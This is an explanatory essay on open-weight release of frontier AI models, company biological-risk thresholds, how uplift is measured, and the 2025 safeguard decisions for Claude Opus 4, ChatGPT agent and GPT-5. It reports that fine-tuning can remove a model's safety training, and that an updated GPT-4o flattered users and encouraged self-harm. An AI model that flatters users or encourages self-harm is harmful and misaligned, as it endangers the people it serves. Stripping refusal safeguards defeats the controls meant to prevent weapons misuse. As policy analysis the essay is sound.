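# Biological-risk thresholds, economic power and the open release of frontier AI models

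## Open weights, misuse thresholds and the claim that misuse comes first

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. A closed model stays on servers that its developer or the developer's partners control, and everyone else uses it over the internet. Meta's Llama 4 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are open-weight models, while the models behind Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT are mostly closed. One worry about publishing the most capable models is that a published model will help somebody kill a great many people. But if developers don't publish them, the worry is that only a few companies or governments will possess a technology that everybody else depends on.

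In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI began to treat new general-purpose models as possibly able to help novices make biological weapons, and gave them stronger protections. None of those models gave its owner anything like economic dominance. If models keep becoming dangerous in biology well before they bring economic power, responsible developers may stop publishing weights long before publication could do much to spread that power.

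### What publishing the weights hands over

Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and they determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis written with guidance from over 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, so anyone who downloads them gets the result of that training for free and needs only the hardware to run the model.

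Bengio and colleagues describe seven degrees of access to AI models. At the first, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the second, people can use it only through a particular application. At the third, outside programmers can send it requests from their own software, and at the fourth, customers can adapt it while the developer keeps the weights. The weights leave the developer's control only at the fifth. The sixth adds the training data and code with restrictions on use, and the seventh removes those restrictions.

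Many releases called "open source" stop at the fifth step, the release of the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that this step matters most for governance because people mainly need the weights to repurpose a model, although they need the data and code to rebuild it from scratch. Licence terms are a weak restraint. Chinese military users allegedly adapted Meta's models even though its licence prohibited military use.

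Repurposing usually means fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. This changes the model's weights and so its behaviour. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, notes in its guide to open models that fine-tuning takes far less computing power than the original training. Developers outside the big companies use it to adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical note-taking.

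Developers also use training to make a model refuse dangerous requests, and someone else can undo that with more training. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defences can at most make removing them onerous. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else.

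A closed model also has protections outside the weights. The developer can filter inputs and outputs, check who its customers are, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. A developer that publishes weights can publish filters too, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use those filters.

A developer also cannot recall model weights once it has published them. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people came to download more than 3 million times a month. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have issued a corrected version but could not have made people switch to it. Hosting sites such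 as Hugging Face can remove a model, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real barrier to casual misusers, but removal doesn't affect the copies people already have.

### Safety frameworks and the place of biology in them

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required protections. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023, and the first company piloted a framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and eight others. Most are built around a promise that, if tests show a model has reached a certain capability, the developer will apply certain protections before releasing it or, in some cases, before training it further. These promises were voluntary at first, but California's SB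 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

A threshold's effect on open weights depends heavily on what the company commits to do when a model crosses it. At the level OpenAI labels "High", the company may still release the model once it has strong enough safeguards in place. Meta's 2025 framework used the same word for a level at which Meta would not release the model at all. OpenAI's approach lets a company keep selling a model above the threshold with filters and monitoring around it, but someone who downloads the weights can leave those out. A threshold that makes a closed model somewhat harder to sell may therefore rule out publishing the same model's weights.

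All of the twelve frameworks except Cohere's name biological weapons, or a wider class of weapons that includes them. Cyberattacks appear about as often, so the scale of the worst case explains better than this count why biology became the most prominent kind of misuse. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls biology "by far the area I'm most worried about", because of its potential for destruction and the difficulty of defending against it. He explained the difficulty of defence in a statement on open-weight models that Anthropic published in July 2026. He fears that an attacker with a sufficiently capable model might move quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even when it goes well, as it did with Covid vaccines.

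It also helped that companies could roughly agree on where to draw the line. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's joint safety body, found in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* that its members' frameworks used slight variations on one test: whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological weapon, compared with the other resources available to them. Developers can run experiments on that question, but they would find it much harder to estimate the probability of an attack, which is what they would ideally like to know. The Forum cautions that information may not be enough for an attacker without a laboratory or materials, so it advises developers to use the threshold mainly to decide when a model needs more assessment or safeguards.

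### Open weights as a counterweight

The case for publishing the strongest models starts with the economics of making them. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, compares AI models to television shows and books, which are expensive to produce but cheap to reproduce. In such markets, successful companies can reinvest their earnings in better products, drive out competitors and gain more market share. NTIA sees a risk that AI will also move towards monopoly or oligopoly.

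Once one developer has paid to train a model and published its weights, everyone else can start from there. If anyone can run a model close to the frontier, no firm or state has a monopoly on such models. Customers who dislike a supplier's prices or rules can run their own copy instead, and no supplier can cut them off. Suppliers have to set their terms accordingly.

That hope has wide support. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), also signed by Meta, Google, OpenAI and well over a hundred other organisations, argues that competition from open models keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". It concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released. Many of the signatories sell chips or cloud computing, or build products on open models, so the letter is better evidence of what much of the industry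 wants than of what open weights achieve. Others with less commercial interest have reached a similar view. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns of an "overconcentration of power" if a handful of closed providers dominate, and of the risk that they capture their own regulators. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who describes himself as neutral on open weights, presents the stakes as the possible difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs".

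Amodei, whose company did not sign the letter, agrees that open weights strengthen competition for at least some uses. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, so the disagreement is mostly about models with dangerous capabilities.

How much of a counterweight open models could be is a separate question. CSET points out that the companies able to train large models from scratch keep most of the expertise even when they publish the weights, and that everyone else then depends on them continuing to publish. Running a large model for many users also takes a lot of hardware, so a country or firm that has the weights but lacks the chips is independent more in theory than in practice. Open models also have to be close in capability to the best closed ones. Alexander estimates that they take about six months to match a closed model. That lag may be tolerable when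 progress is slow, but it could be a very large gap if progress speeds up. Tech Policy Press' *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from Big Tech* finds the answer more uncertain than either enthusiasts or sceptics admit, which seems right.

Still, if open models matter for the distribution of power, they will matter most once models are strong enough that a monopoly on them would be frightening. The following argument is about whether developers will still be publishing weights by then.

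### The argument and what would defeat it

1. In 2025 leading developers treated new general-purpose models as above their biological thresholds.
2. Those models were far from giving anyone a decisive economic advantage, a lead that would let a model's sole holder out-produce its rivals so far that they could not recover.
3. A developer cannot responsibly publish the weights of a model above the biological threshold.
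4. So open general-purpose models stop before the level at which they would check concentrated power.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, considered a similar question in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* (2025), written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections. He asked whether it would be bad for open-weight models to cross the same threshold, and whether people should campaign against it. His hesitant answer is mainly relevant to premise 3.

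Premise 1 is about what companies did. "Treated as above the threshold" means that a developer applied the stronger protections because it could not rule out, or chose to assume, that the model had crossed the threshold. The premise would be false if the companies had released these models under their ordinary protections, or had added the new ones for an unrelated reason. A study showing that the models gave novices no useful help would not refute premise 1. It would weaken premise 3, which depends mostly on the danger being real, because a precaution taken under uncertainty is a poor reason to withhold a model forever.

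Premise 2 would be false if sole possession of a 2025 model could have put one company beyond the reach of its competitors. It could also be true but irrelevant. A model may be power-relevant, meaning that a few holders could use it to noticeably change who has economic or political power, well before it is decisive. If the 2025 models were already power-relevant, slightly less capable open models may already have been partly offsetting the power of those holders, and it would be misleading to say that misuse came first.

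Premise 3 is a judgement about what is responsible, and it depends on facts that could change. Developers might learn to keep hazardous biology out of the training data, so that fine-tuning could not uncover it. The marginal risk of one more release might be small because equally capable models are already available to download, although Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can add up to a large one over successive releases. Or the benefits might outweigh a real danger. Greenblatt expects open models at this level to cause many deaths, but thinks the reduction in later, larger dangers would probably outweigh this harm, chiefly because outside researchers could use the models to study how to keep AI under human control. He would not campaign for such releases, and says he might well think differently if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. Amodei would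 rather judge each model, open or closed, by mandatory tests before release that show whether it is too dangerous.

Premise 4 is supposed to follow from the other three, but as stated it doesn't, because premise 3 concerns what a developer can responsibly do and premise 4 is a prediction about what developers will do. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. Premise 4 would be false if even one developer, anywhere in the world, had a strong enough model and a different view of the risk.

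The step also assumes that the order seen in 2025 will last. It might not if filtering the training data can limit a model's skill in biology without much reducing its general ability, because a developer could then publish a model that is strong at nearly everything else. Better defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, might also reduce the risk enough for developers to move the threshold.

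Even then, open release might stop before models reach the level where it would matter most. Greenblatt thinks publishing weights probably becomes harmful once models can significantly speed up AI research, and he guesses that large companies and governments would be unlikely to want to publish such models anyway. On that view, solving the biological problem would let open release continue for longer, and how much longer would depend on the gap between the biological threshold and the AI-research threshold.

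## What a biological threshold measures

Anthropic and OpenAI set roughly the same biological thresholds in 2025 but worded them differently, and the wording matters when a model is close to the threshold. The companies also had to decide how to test whether a model had reached its threshold, and what to do when the results were inconclusive.

### The wordings

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), sets a threshold called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic backgrounds in science, technology, engineering and mathematics to obtain, produce or deploy such weapons. The comparable level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is High, which a model reaches if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" (help they would not otherwise have had) that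 enables them to create known biological or chemical threats.

OpenAI paraphrased this definition when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's safety report on the release, *ChatGPT agent*, describes High as meaning that the model could meaningfully help a novice "to create severe biological harm". The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If OpenAI meant the phrase in that sense, the paraphrase sets a higher bar, because someone could make a known biological agent without being able to hurt thousands of people with it.

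Each company also defined a higher level. Anthropic's CBRN-4 covered a model that could substantially improve a moderately resourced national weapons programme. Its working definition was a model that could help a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists come close to matching a world-class state-backed team. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or one that can make a dangerous agent without human help once someone connects it to the right equipment. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says more simply that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and Critical capability could introduce new ones.

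In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described this framework as still "the foundation" of its approach and published a separate document on how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has one threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on that model's tests, calls these thresholds CB-1 and CB-2.

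| Level | Developer and year | Who gets the help | What the model helps them do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN-3 | Anthropic, 2025 | People with basic STEM backgrounds | Obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| High | OpenAI, 2025 | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats |
| CB-1 | Anthropic, 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
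| CBRN-4 | Anthropic, 2025 | Moderately resourced state programmes | Develop weapons much better or faster, for example through new designs |
| Critical | OpenAI, 2025 | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole production cycle |
| CB-2 | Anthropic, 2026 | Well-resourced teams | Develop novel weapons without one of the few world-leading specialists they would otherwise need |

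CB-1 is close to CBRN-3, but it omits radiological and nuclear weapons and adds the condition about catastrophic damage. The change from CBRN-4 to CB-2 is larger. Anthropic now envisages a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programmes, and the weapon must be capable of harm on the scale of Covid-19 or worse.

All of these definitions are open to interpretation. Anthropic's 2025 policy had two versions of CBRN-3, one about people who create or obtain weapons "and deploy" them, the other about "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. Help at a single stage is enough to meet the second version, while the first requires help that gets people all the way to using a weapon. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that High is too vague because it could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Anthropic admitted it was uncertain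 how to choose a specific threshold, and kept a confidential list of the capabilities that would make it act.

### Uplift, and compared with what

Help of this kind is usually measured as uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than with a baseline such as the internet alone. Uplift can be expressed as a ratio (the score with the model divided by the score without it) or as a difference (the first score minus the second).

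The same result can look large by one measure and small by the other. Suppose that people using only the internet score 2 out of 100 on some planning task, and people who also have a model score 12. The ratio is 6, but the difference is only 10 points, and the people with the model still get nearly everything wrong. If the scores on an easier task rise from 50 to 90, the ratio is just 1.8, even though people with the model get almost everything right instead of half.

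The scores are usually marks for written plans or test questions, and Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 that it is unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world. If the scores were probabilities that an attack succeeds, the difference between them would be more useful than the ratio. Multiplying the difference by the number of people who try would give the expected number of extra successful attacks, whereas a ratio means little unless the initial risk is known.

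Anthropic used both measures for that model. In one trial, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the model and some without. Anthropic judged that uplift of 5× or more, or "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more, would create significant additional risk, and that uplift of 2.8× or less would be acceptable. It didn't define raw uplift. If raw uplift meant the difference between the two groups' scores as a fraction of full marks, neither the 5× nor the 0.8 limit can be reached once the group without the model averages above 20%. That group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans from the other group would have been only 4× better, or 0.75 higher. So it isn't clear that any model could have reached either limit in this trial.

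The baseline matters as much as the formula. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic considered hypothetical attackers with funding, up to a year and no specialised expertise. It compared what they could do with full access to the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

Measuring uplift against a fixed year keeps the baseline from rising with every release. Suppose people score 10 with the tools of 2023, 35 with everything available today, including open-weight models, and 40 with a new model. The new model's uplift is 4× relative to the 2023 tools and about 1.1× relative to today's. A company that always compared with the present could release a series of slightly better models and find little uplift each time, even as the total uplift became large. Anthropic chose 2023 because it wanted to know how much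 risk the current generations of models were creating. It conceded that the comparison is hard to make, because researchers can't easily limit a control group to the internet as it was in 2023.

A fixed baseline is of limited use in the argument about open weights because it doesn't measure the marginal risk of one more release. In the example, publishing the new model would raise what people can already do by only 5 points, even though its uplift measured from 2023 is large. So a model can be well above CBRN-3 or High and still add little danger if its developer publishes it.

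### Rule-out and rule-in tests

Developers cannot let novices try to make a real weapon, so they test parts of the process and draw conclusions about the whole. Anthropic's 2025 system card divides these tests into two kinds.

A rule-out test measures an ability that a dangerous model would need. If the model scores badly, the developer can be fairly confident that it is below the threshold. A rule-in test is meant to show that the model is above the threshold. The model has to perform well and reliably on realistic tasks, which typically requires a trial with human participants. These trials are much harder to run, and most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests.

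A high score on a rule-out test proves little by itself, because the test covers only part of what a model would need to reach the threshold. One of Anthropic's rule-out tests consisted of difficult virology questions with images. Experts average 22.1% on it, and a lower score from a model would have been reassuring. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, had already beaten the experts, but Anthropic still judged it far enough below CBRN-3 to release it with ordinary protections.

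An evaluation can therefore fail to rule out that a model is dangerous without establishing that it is. For one set of longer virology tasks, Anthropic took a score below 50% as ruling the danger out and a score above 80% as ruling it in, and did more evaluation if the score fell in between. Claude Opus 4 scored above 80% on one of two tasks, but Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the biological threshold. By 2026 the company described a score above 80% on these tasks as a sign of "notable capability".

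Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to make the case that a model was safely below the threshold, using versions of the model without the safety training that might hide what it could do. If it couldn't make that case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". The company expected that it might have to do this for a substantial period with models that were not demonstrably close to it. OpenAI relies more on judgement. It sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, and an internal Safety Advisory Group then considers all the evidence. The group can find that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for more research, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

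### Three things that "reached the threshold" can mean

When a news report says that a model has reached a biological threshold, the developer may have shown that the model is above it, been unable to show that the model is below it, or chosen to treat the model as above it whatever the evidence. The third can occur with either of the others, because it describes what the developer does rather than what it knows.

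Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections both by choice and because it was uncertain whether the model had reached the threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that, after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to give its next most advanced model these protections even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them and to start improving them early. It then couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold, and it reserved the right to remove the protections if the model turned out to be below it. OpenAI, too, called its treatment of ChatGPT agent "precautionary" and said it lacked "definitive evidence".

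A hypothetical model called Heron illustrates the practical difference. It scores 65% on the virology tasks, and novices who use it do three times as well as those who don't, between Anthropic's limits of 2.8× and 5×. The developer can't rule out that Heron has crossed the threshold, so it adds the stronger protections. Newspapers then report that Heron can help amateurs make bioweapons.

Six months later, a larger and better trial finds either that the true uplift is 8×, so Heron was dangerous all along, or that it is 1.2×, so it never was. Nobody could tell which was true on the day of release. People using Heron over the internet would have lost little either way, but the difference is crucial to whether the developer should publish the weights. If the uplift is 1.2×, withholding them prevents almost no harm. A rival that ran no tests and added the protections because its previous model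 had them would know even less about its model's uplift, and might get the same headline.

The larger trial may also never happen. Anthropic notes in the 2026 system card that exactly whether a model has crossed the threshold matters less once the protections are in place, so the company may discuss the question in less detail. Anthropic finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1, and it treats Claude Opus 5 as having that capability. It ran only automated biological tests on Opus 5, with no new trial on people, because it judged the model less capable in this area than Claude Mythos 5, which it had already released. This is reasonable for a company that plans to keep its weights private, but it leaves outsiders with poor evidence about what would happen if a company published the weights of a model like this.

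### Developers set their own thresholds

The companies write these definitions, judge their own models against them and can change them later. Garrison Lovely's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), published the day Claude Opus 4 was released, criticizes this in detail. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third, including tests that would give early warning of the fourth. When it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections, its policy broadly described the next capability threshold but didn't include the detailed warning tests. Anthropic had dropped the commitment in an earlier revision of the policy, arguing that capabilities don't naturally come in discrete levels.

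Lovely asks what a commitment means if a company can walk it back without public scrutiny. One reader wondered whether Anthropic had technically kept its promise, since it had only treated the model as having reached the third level. So whether a company has kept its word can also depend on whether its model has reached a threshold or is only being treated as if it had.

An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company could change the policy at any time. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public list of versions with a summary of each change, and calls the policy a living document. In 2024 the company stopped fixing its tests in advance because such tests might miss new dangers or be stricter than the danger warranted. OpenAI also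 presents its revisions as the result of experience and better science.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also kept the option of relaxing their safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic said it would acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's 2026 policy goes further and separates what the company will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because the company says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone.

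Lovely's complaint seems right, if incomplete, and Anthropic now partly agrees. Its 2026 policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their models are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Even under California's SB 53, developers write the frameworks they have to follow.

In 2025, both companies added protections to models they had not shown to be dangerous, which doesn't fit very well with the usual worry that a company will bend a threshold to avoid restricting its own product. For open weights, a bias toward calling models dangerous may matter more. A company that sells access to a closed model loses much less by calling it dangerous than it would if it wanted to publish the weights. Outsiders can't fully check that judgment, because Anthropic keeps some of its biological test results and thresholds secret.

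## The three decisions of 2025: Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, and OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July and GPT-5 on 7 August. Each time, the company treated the model as above its biological threshold while saying it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to meet it. The evidence varied a lot. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on several tests, whereas GPT-5 scored about the same as o3, an older OpenAI model that the company had not treated as High.

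### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic tested versions of Opus 4 from several points in its training, including some without the safety training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Some versions were better at biology and others at hacking or working autonomously, so the internal capabilities report included the scores of every version, not just the one to be released. One team wrote the report and a second team criticised it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety framework, then made the decision.

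The most direct evidence about uplift came from a planning trial. Anthropic hired outside participants through two firms, SepalAI and Mercor, and gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed, but no hints about how to use it. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans on how well they handled the key steps.

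The control group averaged 25%. People with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released on the same day, averaged 42%, and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4, compared with 1.53× for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the previous round of testing. Every participant, including those with Opus 4, made critical failures in their plan.

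Opus 4's uplift was below the 2.8× limit for acceptable risk, but Anthropic described the result as "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3", the level of protection associated with the CBRN-3 threshold.

That caution seems reasonable, because the model would have reached 2.8× if the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, even with no change in the Opus 4 group's plans. In a group of 8 to 10 people, one or two weaker plans could have made that difference. But the caution also means that 2.8× was not really a pass mark, since Anthropic judged 1.70× low enough and 2.53× too close, and didn't say where between them the line was.

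The other tests gave mixed results:

| Test | Anthropic's limits | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning trial | 2.8× or less is acceptable, 5× or more adds significant risk | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules a model out, above 80% rules it in | 55% | 83% |
| Second long virology task | Same as for the first task | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

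The virology scores count each model's best result in five attempts. On the weapons questions, Opus 4 did no better than Sonnet 4 and slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten the experts on 18. Anthropic thought human marking made this test unreliable. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, supplied a test of whether models could get past DNA suppliers' checks on orders, and no model completed the whole task. Anthropic's limit for the four sets of general laboratory questions was human-level performance on all of them. Opus 4 matched or beat people on three and did much worse on the fourth.

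Anthropic also relied on outside experts. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the models over three days and concluded that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain steps in acquiring a weapon, but still made errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Some other outside testers said that Opus 4 "performed qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Anthropic cited this remark, along with the better test scores, when it explained why it was activating the new protections, although such a remark can't be measured against a threshold.

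Sonnet 4 kept the ordinary protections. Deloitte found it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7 and clearly below Opus 4, and its uplift in the planning trial was well under the limit. But Anthropic acknowledged that the trial had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4, which was probably weaker than the released one. Both of the model's virology scores were also in the middle range, where Anthropic's own rules called for more evaluation. If the company had applied its limits mechanically, the planning trial would have cleared both models and the second virology task would have cleared neither. Instead, it weighed the results together and decided that the gap between the models was wide enough to treat them differently.

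Anthropic's decision about Opus 4 was essentially about biology. CBRN-3 also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic ran no tests of its own on those and relied on government partners. The company was much more confident that the model was below CBRN-4, the next threshold up. On the automated tests for that level, Opus 4 did about as well as Sonnet 3.7, and outside experts thought it unlikely to help specialists much with new weapons.

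The test results may have mattered less to the decision than this detail suggests, because Anthropic had decided before the release to give Opus 4 the stronger protections. Its launch announcement said that its policy allowed it to use a higher standard of protection even when it was not sure a model needed it. Even if the uplift in the planning trial had been only 1.5×, Opus 4 would probably have launched with the same protections. A worse result for Sonnet 4 could have made more difference, since Anthropic had not planned to give that model the stronger protections.

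Anthropic officially called the decision "a precautionary, provisional action". Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, sounded more alarmed in an interview with TIME. He said of someone trying to make something like Covid or a more dangerous flu that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible", a remark quoted in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The two statements are compatible, but people who read only the interview would have thought the danger greater than people who knew that everyone in the planning trial had made critical failures.

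### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent can search the web and run code, and the model behind it belongs to the same family as o3. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a long series of biological tests, many of them on a version of the model trained to be helpful without refusing. The tests didn't show a large advance overall.

ChatGPT agent scored no higher than earlier models on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. All the models, even the older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%, so by then a good score on this test was weak evidence of whether a model was dangerous.

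ChatGPT agent had the best score of any model OpenAI compared on 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but it still scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with PhDs. OpenAI had previously reported a score of 43% for o3 with web access, but lowered that figure after doing more to remove contamination, which happens when a model finds the answers online instead of working them out.

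A third set of questions covered practical knowledge that people usually learn in the laboratory. Every model scored above 63%, the 80th-percentile score among PhD experts, but none reached the experts' consensus score of 80%.

SecureBio's testers found a clearer improvement. They thought the agent was roughly as good as o3 on most tasks but better when a task depended on finding and combining many sources. They gave it ten very hard biology questions of this kind, chosen because o3 usually got them wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

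The literature test had only ten questions, and choosing questions that an older model fails gives any newer model an advantage. But SecureBio chose 15 hard virology questions in much the same way, and the agent failed those just as o3 did. So the gain on the literature questions probably came from better searching. OpenAI reported that two other SecureBio tests went wrong because the product seemed to change during testing. The agent began to answer after one short step of reasoning instead of a long search, and its scores fell below o3's.

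OpenAI also invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the agent. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. Its answers were close to those of a specialist, but it was less reliable when it had to carry out a task itself. The experts expected it to be most helpful to graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. Inexperienced people would still need practical skills and good judgement, and the model's mistakes could set even somewhat experienced people back by months.

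That finding is an awkward fit with the High threshold, which is defined by help to novices. The experts did worry about a resourceful, persistent novice. OpenAI treated help to experts as a second danger that its safeguards had to cover, but such help doesn't count towards the official threshold. A separate group of experts tested whether the model could help design new kinds of biological threat, which is closer to the Critical level. They found no significant uplift beyond existing resources.

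OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended treating the release as High. The company argued that its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of the threshold, and that several recent improvements could together take a model over it, even if each might look minor by itself. OpenAI might therefore have crossed the threshold while still waiting for a single large jump in capability.

This is a good argument for acting before there is proof, but it doesn't determine when to act. OpenAI could have used it to justify treating o3 as High, or waiting for one more model. It most likely acted in July because the agent could search and combine sources, an ability that SecureBio thought gave it some "qualitatively new capabilities" that a malicious user would find useful. OpenAI reported that view but emphasized incremental improvement when it explained the decision.

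### GPT-5

GPT-5 is a system of several models. A fast model answers most questions, a slower one called gpt-5-thinking handles the harder ones, and a router chooses between them. OpenAI, in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), applied the High classification to gpt-5-thinking. SecureBio tested that model on five sets of questions and compared it with o3, with Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, and with human experts who answered questions matched to their specialities:

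| Test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Grok 4 | Human experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology | 41.4% | 42.0% | not given | 22.6% |
| Virology, text-only questions | 46.0% | 44.8% | 45.8% | not given |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 51.4% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 51.7% | 32.4% |
| World-class biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | 37.4% | not given |

All three models scored far above the human experts, but gpt-5-thinking did not consistently outscore o3. Its largest lead over o3 was 3.5 points, on the world-class biology questions, where both models' scores varied by about 3 points from run to run. On human pathogens, it scored 4.6 points below o3. On a long virology design task, SecureBio also compared versions of the two models without the usual refusals. GPT-5 scored 0.825 and o3 scored 0.830.

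OpenAI's own tests led to much the same conclusion. ChatGPT agent still had the best score on the faulty protocols, and o3 on practical laboratory knowledge. OpenAI had also built a new test with three questions on each of 52 protocols that scientists had used themselves and that were not available online. gpt-5-thinking had the best score on that test, one percentage point ahead of o3.

OpenAI had released o3 without treating it as High, so better biology scores can't explain why it treated GPT-5 differently. The company repeated almost word for word that it lacked "definitive evidence" and was taking a precautionary approach. It then gave a new reason, saying that the model "remains on the cusp" of being able to reach the threshold and that OpenAI was treating it as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for updates that might make it more capable.

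OpenAI had argued for ChatGPT agent that a series of small improvements might already have taken its models over the threshold, but it protected GPT-5 mainly to prepare for later versions. Anthropic had given a similar reason for protecting Opus 4 early, but it also had a trial in which the uplift was close to the company's limit. OpenAI had much less evidence that GPT-5 was more dangerous than the models before it. OpenAI would also have found it hard to justify weaker protections for GPT-5 three weeks after adding stronger ones to a product with similar abilities.

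GPT-5 was also the first model treated as High that OpenAI offered through its API, which lets outside programmers build the model into their own products. OpenAI therefore had to consider misuse by other businesses' customers. Because the model was so near the threshold, OpenAI also ran its biological tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro, a setting that uses more computing power on each question and can score higher. It treated the model as High with or without that setting.

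### Who decided, and what happened to the classifications

Anthropic and OpenAI each made the final judgement about their own models. Outside organisations provided much of the evidence but had no vote in the decisions. Some of them worked for both companies. SecureBio, for example, helped develop Anthropic's virology tasks and tested both OpenAI releases. The companies' similar conclusions are not entirely independent, because a flaw in SecureBio's methods could have affected both.

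The evidence was strongest for Opus 4, because Anthropic had a controlled trial with novices, while the biological tests that OpenAI listed for its two releases consisted of questions, computer tasks and expert assessments. ChatGPT agent came next. It showed a modest improvement in research skills that its testers thought a malicious user could exploit. For GPT-5 there was almost no sign of an increase over o3. All three decisions support the premise that leading developers treated new general-purpose models as above their biological thresholds. The GPT-5 decision is much weaker support for the idea that publishing such a model would be dangerous, because OpenAI made that decision largely to prepare for future models.

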